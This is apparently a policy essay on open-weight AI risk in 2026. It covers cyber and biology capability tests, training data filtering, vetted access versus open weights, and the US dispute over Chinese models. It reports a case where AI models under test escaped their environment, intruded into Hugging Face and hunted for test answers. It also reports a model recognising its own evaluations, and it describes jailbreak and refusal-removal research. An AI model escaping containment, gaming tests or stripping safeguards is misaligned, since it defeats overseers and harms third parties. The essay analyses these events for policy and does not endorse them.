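Moonshot's Kimi K3 soon did better than GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two governments published the results on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole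 attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

The agencies also tested whether Kimi K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32% for progress towards this, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the best closed models managed for about 20 of the 41 flaws. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, similarly found Kimi K3 much more reliable than earlier open-weight models in long attacks, but recorded no verified successes on its hardest tasks.

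The single completed attack suggests that Kimi K3 can break into small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gives it a way in and tells it to attack. The simulation was easier than many real targets because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The two agencies called their results preliminary.

NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, noted that people can get around any open-weight model's safeguards if they run the model themselves. This includes GLM-5.2, which NIST found might resist attempts to talk it out of its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Such resistance is useful against casual misuse, mostly through hosting services.

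AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported on October 24 that Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking capabilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. The reduction may not have been enough. According to *The most significant finding* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary that ChatGPT wrote, UK AISI reported on December 8 that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. If this second-hand account is accurate, anyone could download a model with comparable ability on those tests about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

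These results make Premise 1 much more plausible for hacking than it was in 2023. They don't show how many real attacks will succeed, because that also depends on whether defenders gain as much from the same models.

### Tests of biological ability

The best closed models now answer questions about practical biology better than most specialists. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shortly before release, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. The model scored 52% on 322 questions about practical virology, many of them about why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong, which was higher than the score of any human expert who had taken the test.

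Open-weight models may not be far behind closed ones. The nonprofit SaferAI placed the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set.

Kimi K3's refusals in tests for hidden biological hazards may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* examined the model's responses to biology tasks designed to test such refusals. In more than a quarter of its runs, the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, nearly eight times as often as any other model in the comparison.

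High scores on written questions don't show that a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, because the laboratory work may be the harder part. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. Today's models are far more capable, so those studies are little evidence of what current models can do. There is less public evidence about open-weight models for biology than for hacking, which is worrying because a mistake about biology could kill many more people.

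### Training without dangerous knowledge

One solution to the problem of removable safeguards is to publish models that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford University, tested this in 2025 by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about sensitive biology. A simple program flagged documents containing suspicious terms. In one version of the method, a small AI model then reviewed some of the flagged documents and put back those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

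The filtered models did much worse on questions about sensitive biology, but about as well as before on unrelated subjects. The filtering also remained effective when O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that had learned the material and then received the best existing safeguards.

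The results have several limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for instance through a search tool, and no tested combination of safeguards withstood the strongest attack. The models were small and had no training as assistants, and the tests used multiple-choice questions on relatively harmless topics as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Ten thousand steps is a modest amount of training for a determined attacker, though O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good training material would be harder. The dataset they used and its tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create.

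Results from other models are mixed. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological data it used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores. This suggests that a developer has to remove nearly all the relevant documents. Filtering also seems less durable in models that learn from DNA or protein sequences. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) found that filtering selectively removed the targeted abilities from protein models, but that fine-tuning could sometimes restore them. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* likewise warns that harmful knowledge may survive filtering in these models.

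Filtering also produces only one version of a model, so a vaccine researcher loses the same knowledge as a terrorist. A developer could train a second model on everything, but this would be extremely expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a cheaper method, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. They add a small removable module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, most of what it learns goes into the virology module, while its general weights change little or not at all. The developer can later delete the module and most of the knowledge with it.

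In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist programming. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. Because each module can be kept or deleted, one training run yields sixteen possible versions of the model. The method also worked better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels.

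A developer could use this method to publish a version without the virology module and give only vetted laboratories access to the complete model. The published file would not contain the module, so no one could turn it back on. Amodei mentioned the research in July as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

This approach is still far from practical use. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, while Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. Roland and colleagues have yet to work out how to train such a model to follow instructions, and they measured how well it predicted text, not what it could help someone do. Larger models also still did better than smaller ones on the subjects they were meant to lose, although they fell further behind ordinary models of the same size.

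Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Hacking may well be one, because a programmer who can find and repair a flaw already knows much of what an attacker needs. A developer might be able to remove most knowledge of dangerous biological viruses without disappointing many customers, but removing everything useful to a hacker would probably make the model worse at programming.

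## Whether outside scrutiny and wide access make AI safer

A model that can find a flaw in a program can help people exploit the flaw or repair it. Many supporters of open weights think that publishing them makes the world safer on balance. They claim that outsiders will find and fix a model's faults if anyone can examine it, and that defenders will gain more than attackers if everyone has a capable model. People often treat these claims as one, but a model could withstand years of outside scrutiny and still help criminals more than their victims.

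### The comparison with open source software

In Microsoft's July 2026 letter, a group of companies argued that open source software had already shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's August essay that more people can find vulnerabilities in widely used open systems and harden those systems, and that users can easily upgrade to the latest version.

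The history of software partly supports the claim that outside scrutiny improves safety. In 2014, researchers found a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, an open source program that much of the web used to encrypt traffic. The flaw let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. The faulty code had been public for two years, but only a handful of people maintained the program and hardly anyone else was checking it. After the discovery, programmers fixed the flaw with a few lines of code that anyone could inspect and install.

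Repairing a model is much harder. A programmer can usually find the lines that cause a flaw and change them without disturbing the rest, but nobody can read a model's weights this way. Fine-tuning can suppress a bad answer, but it changes many weights at once, and the model may still give that answer when someone words the question differently. Software maintainers combine repairs from many people every day, whereas AI developers have no established way to do this for weights. The developer usually has to correct the fault in its next model.

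Users also have less reason to replace a model that helps with cyberattacks than to install a security fix on a web server they run. The flaw in the web server endangers their own server, while the model mostly endangers other people. Zuckerberg's point about upgrades therefore applies to faults that bother a model's users, such as wrong answers, but not to the faults that matter most for misuse.

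A closed model is harder for outsiders to examine but easier to repair. The provider can correct a fault for every user at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers found that problem without the weights. Peter Swire, a legal scholar, argued in 2004 that secrecy protects a system best against a first attack, and much less well if attackers can keep trying and share what they learn. People can test a public chatbot thousands of times, so keeping its weights private is unlikely to hide its weaknesses for long.

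### Research that needed openness

Outsiders have learned things from open weights that they could not have learned by sending questions to a chatbot. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues looked for strings of odd characters that would make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. They used the weights of small open models to calculate which changes to a string would bring the model closer to complying. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, so research on open models showed the companies a weakness in their closed ones.

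In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen open-weight chat models and found that refusals depended largely on one pattern in the numbers a model computes internally. When they suppressed the pattern, the models complied with harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. These outside researchers made a valuable discovery about how shallow safety training can be, but they explained the fault without fixing it, and their method gave people an easy way to remove a model's safeguards.

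Some research needs the original training data and checkpoints saved during training, as well as the final weights. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024), the Olmo study that the OSI cites, used passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, so that the model could not already have learned the facts in them. The researchers resumed training from early, middle and late checkpoints of Olmo, using the original data with the passages mixed in. Some runs repeated the same passage ten times, some used paraphrases, and others included the passage only once.

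After each training step, the researchers measured how probable the model considered the correct ending of a sentence about an invented fact. This probability jumped when the model trained on the passage and fell again as it trained on other text. They measured forgetting by calculating how much of the gain remained:

share retained = (later score − score before the passage) ÷ (peak score − score before the passage)

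The score is the logarithm of the probability. A result of 1 means the model kept the whole gain, and 0 means it lost all of it. Repeating a passage word for word produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, but the model lost those gains faster. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each passage than one with 1 billion, but later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones. These results help explain why models are bad at obscure facts, which they may forget before the facts appear again in training.

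Chang and colleagues chose Olmo because its developer had published the model's checkpoints, the order of its training data and the internal state of the training process. A closed developer could run the same experiment on its own model, but outsiders could not repeat it to check the result. The study is good evidence that openness helps science but weaker evidence that it makes AI safer, because the researchers were not trying to repair a dangerous fault, and models this small may not behave like the largest ones.

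### Vetted access to closed models

A closed developer can also invite selected outsiders to examine its models. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning those models write before answering.

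In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

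Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported in an article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Under the terms he described, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

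SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) had already rejected the comparison with bank examiners in September, arguing that METR has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw, and is too close to the companies it examines. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The October terms partly answer these concerns by ruling out a veto, but METR still works at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government examiner.

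The table compares what outsiders can do with each kind of access.

| | Ordinary use of a closed model | Vetted access, as METR has had | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can examine the model | Any customer | People the company chooses | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Can they see unreleased models? | No | Yes | No |
| Can they repeat a test years later? | Only if the provider still offers the model | Only if the access continues | Yes |
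| Can the company end the access? | Yes | Yes | No |

Vetted access can let outsiders examine a company's incidents, safety practices and unreleased models, none of which a download reveals. Someone who downloads Muse Spark Open learns very little about Muse Wonder. But open weights let critics the company would never invite run their own tests. Irene Solaiman, now Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Open weights make tests easier to repeat because any laboratory can test exactly the same file.

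### Who gains more from wide access?

Zuckerberg's main example of how wide access helps defenders is a superintelligence that specialises in cybersecurity. He writes in Meta's essay that one person with sole access could probably break into almost any system, but if everyone had access, people would use it to harden and update every system, making them all more secure than they are today. He thinks this will definitely be true once AI makes most of the world's code verifiably secure.

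Anthropic also expects AI to make important software much safer in the long run. The disagreement is mostly about the years before then, when attackers can use AI to search old programs for flaws that nobody has fixed. Zuckerberg's example leaves out that period. It also compares only a model held by one party with a model available to everyone, although a developer could give defenders access first and everyone else later.

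The companies behind Microsoft's letter argued that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. This seems right, but a closed provider could meet that need by giving defenders special access. Identifying all the defenders would be harder, because every hospital, town council and volunteer programmer with a computer network has to defend it, and no provider can vet them all quickly.

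Dario Amodei disputed the claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders, saying in Anthropic's July statement that it was at least as likely to favour attackers. He worried most about biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He wanted developers to settle such questions by testing models before release.

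Testing can show how much a model would help an attacker, but how quickly the rest of society would respond depends on what the defenders have to do and is hard to test.

### When publication favours defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when publishing research helps people prevent misuse more than it helps them commit it. Publication helps defenders more if attackers already know the information or would soon discover it, and if defenders can find a good fix and spread it quickly and cheaply. They noted that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more, but warned AI researchers against assuming the same of AI.

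Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that runs many websites. If criminals are already exploiting it, publishing the details gives them little new information and alerts everyone else. If they don't know about it, she can tell the program's maintainers privately and wait for them to prepare a fix. The software industry usually allows 90 days for this. Most flaws can be fixed by rewriting the faulty code. A web browser that updates itself gets the fix easily, but the computer that controls a pump at a waterworks may not get it for years. Disclosure usually helps defenders more than attackers if maintainers get some notice and users install updates.

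Publishing a model that finds flaws is different from publishing a single flaw, because the model can help attackers find thousands of weaknesses that no maintainer has heard of. Defenders can search for the same weaknesses, but they have to repair all the serious ones, while an attacker needs only one. Publication therefore favours defence only if people can repair flaws about as fast as models find them.

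**An engineered pathogen.** Suppose instead that a model can explain how to make a virus more dangerous and how to solve the practical problems of producing it. Some of this information is already public, but few people have the skill to use it, so the model might greatly increase what attackers can do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and wanted to kill, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain, a mistake that a good model might have helped it avoid.

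Defenders might fail to find a vaccine, as with HIV after four decades of research. Even a successful vaccine takes time. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing and manufacturing took most of the year. By the end of 2021, only about half of the world's population had received a full course. AI may speed up vaccine design, but design was already the fastest step.

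A rough calculation shows how much the two cases can differ. If defenders first learn of the danger from publication, people are exposed for the time needed to find a fix plus the time needed to spread it, minus the time attackers need to prepare.

| Days (all numbers invented) | Software flaw | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fix | 14 | 300 |
| Spreading the fix | 30 | 400 |
| Attackers' preparation | 10 | 100 |
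| Exposure without notice | 34 | 600 |
| Exposure if defenders get 45 days' notice | None | 555 |

A month and a half of notice solves the problem for software but makes little difference for pathogens. It might help even less than the table suggests, because vaccine makers wouldn't know which pathogen to prepare for.

Some defences work against many pathogens and can be put in place before an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and better ventilation slows the spread of any airborne disease. Zuckerberg wants to restrict dangerous materials because he expects them to be easier to control than knowledge. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because doing so is less profitable than hacking. He admits that there are few precedents to judge by. Aum Shinrikyo's failure suggests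 that lack of skill has also protected people.

Hacking and biology also differ in how many defenders need the model. Almost every organisation has software to protect, but fairly few laboratories and companies develop vaccines, and a provider could vet them. Amodei's doubts about wide access therefore seem much better justified for biology than for hacking.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an AI system had broken into part of its network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. It accessed a limited set of internal data, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered public models or datasets.

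The company's security staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder using leading closed models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands, because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

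People soon cited the incident in the debate over AI safeguards. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security". Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that open models had let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". In its own disclosure, the company was more cautious and said that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Zuckerberg says in Meta's essay that companies such as Hugging Face relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities. That doesn't quite match the disclosure, in which Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack.

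On July 21, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the intruder was a combination of its own closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. They escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion when OpenAI contacted it.

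This is strong evidence that defenders can need a capable model they control. It also shows that closed weights don't prevent an attack if the developer loses control of the model. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, observed that the defenders had less access to capable tools than the attacker. It proposed tiered access for professionals, with real accountability, as an alternative to choosing between unrestricted models and heavily guarded ones.

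After the incident, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders greater use of its models. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, its staff might have avoided the refusals and not needed GLM-5.2, though they would still have had to send sensitive data to another company. A smaller victim might have struggled to host a model as large as GLM-5.2.

One incident can't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face's investigators used an open model against an intruder that didn't need one, but other attackers may benefit from openness. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

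### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026, instead of releasing Claude Mythos Preview to the public, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model, which had exceptional hacking ability, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, said that the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous leading model.

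Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open source projects. The model flagged 6,202 flaws it rated as serious. Anthropic and independent security firms checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. If the same share of the rest were serious, the search found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

Fixing the flaws was much slower. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance counted flaws of all severities and found that maintainers had confirmed fixes for 97 of 1,596. Many maintainers of open source software are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on sale.

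In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also thought the data seemed fishy, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since attackers could use them, but its secrecy also made the claims hard to check. Mozilla's figures suggest that Mythos was a large improvement on Anthropic's earlier model, though they don't show how it compared with other companies' models.

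The results support giving defenders early access, because defenders found and repaired some serious flaws before others could use the model to exploit them. The results don't show that the head start was long enough. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations on June 2, and a week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Publishing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have given many more defenders the model, but it would not have given more time to maintainers, who already had more reports than they could handle.

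Developers of open-weight models can give defenders a similar head start. Z.ai gave its security partners one during the two-week delay before it published GLM-5.3. Axios reported that Z.ai claimed its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that it offered to scan open source projects for their maintainers. But maintainers in Anthropic's project needed an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. At that rate, even a maintainer who heard about a flaw on the first day of Z.ai's delay would have finished the fix only as the weights came out, and most users could not have installed it by then.

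## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

By 2026 most of the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies, so the American debate about restricting such models was partly about China. In mid-July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and said it would release the weights on July 27. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* described the model as approaching the best American ones at a fraction of the cost.

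On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the Trump administration wanted to act against Chinese models and had tried before. In 2025, officials had considered four measures:

- adding several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in the hope of cutting off American access to their models
- publishing an official warning about Chinese AI companies
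- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains against Chinese open models

Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four, but some of those officials had since left. One source told Axios that the administration could use procurement rules, threats and public pressure to get companies to drop Chinese models without a ban.

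David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open source competitors. Axios reported another source's claim that leading labs or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months. It did not name the labs, so this is weak evidence against any particular company.

Later that week, the administration said it supported open models but not copying. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that did this covertly and on an industrial scale.

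### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

On July 24, technology companies published their letter against restrictions. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 77 signatories. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 235 by August 2, and Microsoft later listed about 270. Google and OpenAI at first stayed out but signed over the first weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American lab that had declined.

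The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that companies could save expensive frontier models for the hardest problems and use cheap, specialised ones for everything else. They also wanted protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits open weights less well than products a maker can recall, because the weights are permanently public by the time anyone can demonstrate a serious harm.

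Dario Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argued that this danger did not depend on whether the government published the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He also worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but thought banning American businesses from using open models would not prevent them, because the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

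Amodei's argument is a strong one against a ban as a safety measure, because a criminal abroad can download Kimi K3 whether or not an American company may use it. But it does not address some officials' other concerns, about hidden flaws in Chinese models and dependence on Chinese suppliers.

He proposed instead that the United States stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow. He also proposed requiring developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He spoke favourably of industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

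### From August to December

In early August, the White House settled on a testing framework that left out open models. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that an order President Trump signed in June asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Under the framework, companies can submit closed models voluntarily. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it unclear which models the framework covered.

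In his August 10 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg opposed restricting access to foreign open models, arguing that this would leave Americans with worse AI and put control of it in fewer hands. He wanted American open models to win by being the best in the world. To help them, he asked the government to relax restrictions on training data, saying these restrictions burdened American labs more than foreign ones.

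The OSI campaigned on similar lines. In *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*, the August newsletter, OSI executive director Duane O’Brien (2026) told members that "openness doesn't check passports". O'Brien argued that the rest of the world would keep using open models, so restrictions would only make Americans less able to study and secure them, and that start-ups and small teams would suffer first. The OSI had made this case in comments to the White House and in its work with the G7.

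On September 15, the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) announced a joint statement with the Open Forum for AI, a university-led group. The two groups called for more investment in American open models and for collaboration between industry, universities and government. O'Brien's warning is a persuasive argument against a general ban, but a rule covering only government contractors could still let researchers study Chinese models.

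On November 20, two Republican House committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month investigation. The report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to Huawei network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment.

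American companies rely on Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that they help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one could take six months.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly right, because a carrier needs its supplier for parts and updates, whereas Airbnb can keep running its copy of Alibaba's Qwen even if Alibaba stops publishing models. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The committees also accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

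The comparison is stronger for hidden flaws. Developers can rename a model and build it into other products, which makes the model harder to find than a radio on a mast. Companies may also come to depend on future versions, which Chinese developers could withhold or charge for. In June, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued that widespread use of Chinese models creates this kind of leverage even if nobody in Beijing plans to exploit it.

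The chairs wrote that an American developer had found Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks, and that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also cited public reports that someone had broken into several South Korean financial institutions with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This evidence supports the view that open weights can help attackers, but keeping Chinese models out of American companies would not have protected the South Korean institutions.

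Most of the chairs' proposals were narrower than a ban. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, their twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also called for an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials", which would presumably list the models inside a product. A contract ban would be hard to apply without such a list, because a federal contractor could use a Chinese model without knowing it. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, a Chinese model.

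The same day, AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) carried a Reuters report that officials had discussed making companies disclose on their websites whether they used Chinese models. Customers would learn little from a simple label, because it would not distinguish a company that runs Qwen on American servers from one that sends data to China. Lawmakers would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. Thomson Reuters, for instance, uses a version of Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained".

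By then, officials had taken no action against Chinese developers over their open models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one relevant bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, in the spring, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft*. The bill would set up a process for deterring Chinese theft of American AI, so it targets copying rather than the publication of weights.

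### Where the parties agree

The press often reported the dispute as being for or against a ban, but the main public participants proposed more specific things.

| Party | Restrictions on open weights | Distillation | Testing | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the July letter | No premature restrictions | Protect the technique; use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction | No mandatory test | Computing power for start-ups and researchers; shared datasets and tools |
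| Anthropic | No ban | Crack down on industrial-scale operations | Mandatory for all sufficiently capable models | Chip controls |
| Zuckerberg | None, even on foreign models | Protect it as a form of learning | Share unfinished models with the government, with no fixed review period | Chip controls; fewer limits on training data |
| House chairs | Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions | Impose costs on illicit extraction | Evaluate Chinese models systematically | An American open-weight initiative |

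None of them wanted to ban open-weight models as a category. Amodei said he agreed with the letter's approach to distillation and with its claim that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He and Zuckerberg supported chip controls, which the letter did not mention. Zuckerberg, the OSI and the House chairs all wanted better American open models.

The parties still disagree most about whether the government should be able to delay the release of a very capable model until someone has tested it. They also disagree about how far to keep Chinese models out of sensitive work and about which kinds of distillation are wrong.

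### What each party stands to gain

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. All three of its proposals would probably help its business. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and it can afford safety tests more easily than a small open-weight developer can. But it said publicly that it did not want a ban on Chinese models, which would also have helped it.

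Nvidia benefits when more people use AI of any kind and loses sales when the government restricts chip exports. DoorDash, another signatory, chose Chinese models that might cost a lot to replace. SpaceX, which owns the company that makes Cursor, also signed. Looser rules on training data would help Meta's closed models as well as its open ones.

It is harder to explain why Google and OpenAI signed, because they sell closed models that compete with open ones. They may have found the letter's arguments convincing. They may also have wanted to avoid the criticism that Anthropic was getting, and signing had little downside because the letter did not commit anyone to publishing a model.

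The OSI is not listed among the letter's signatories, though the Linux Foundation and Mozilla both signed. It has no models to sell, but its August newsletter lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among its sponsors. The OSI was promoting openness long before these companies had AI models to sell, so their money probably doesn't explain its position, even though almost everyone in the dispute proposed something that suited them.

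### Is distillation unfair?

Some distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is fair. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta trained Muse Glimmer partly on the outputs of its own larger model, Muse Spark. Anthropic objects when competitors use distillation to copy another lab's work without permission. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reported that, before the July dispute, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of campaigns to "illicitly extract Claude's capabilities". Anthropic accepted that distillation could be legitimate, but objected to competitors using it to gain powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost.

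One objection to distillation concerns the methods used. According to PPC Land, Anthropic says that large-scale distillation often involves many fake accounts, and that it can often identify them only after much of the copying is done. Using fake accounts to get around a company's rules is dishonest, whatever one thinks of distillation. But this objection does not apply to someone who trains a model on Claude's answers after other people have posted them online. Mishcon de Reya considered breach of contract the strongest legal claim against distillation in most cases, but noted that terms of service do not bind people who never agreed to them.

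Anthropic's complaint about time and cost is different because it would apply even to an honest customer. In a hypothetical case, a lab spends $1 billion to develop a model and a competitor copies most of its abilities for $50 million. The competitor can charge much less, and the next lab may decide that developing a model isn't worth the investment. Governments grant patents for a similar reason. But patents expire, and the law lets companies imitate each other in many other ways, so this argument supports some protection rather than a complete ban on learning from a competitor's model.

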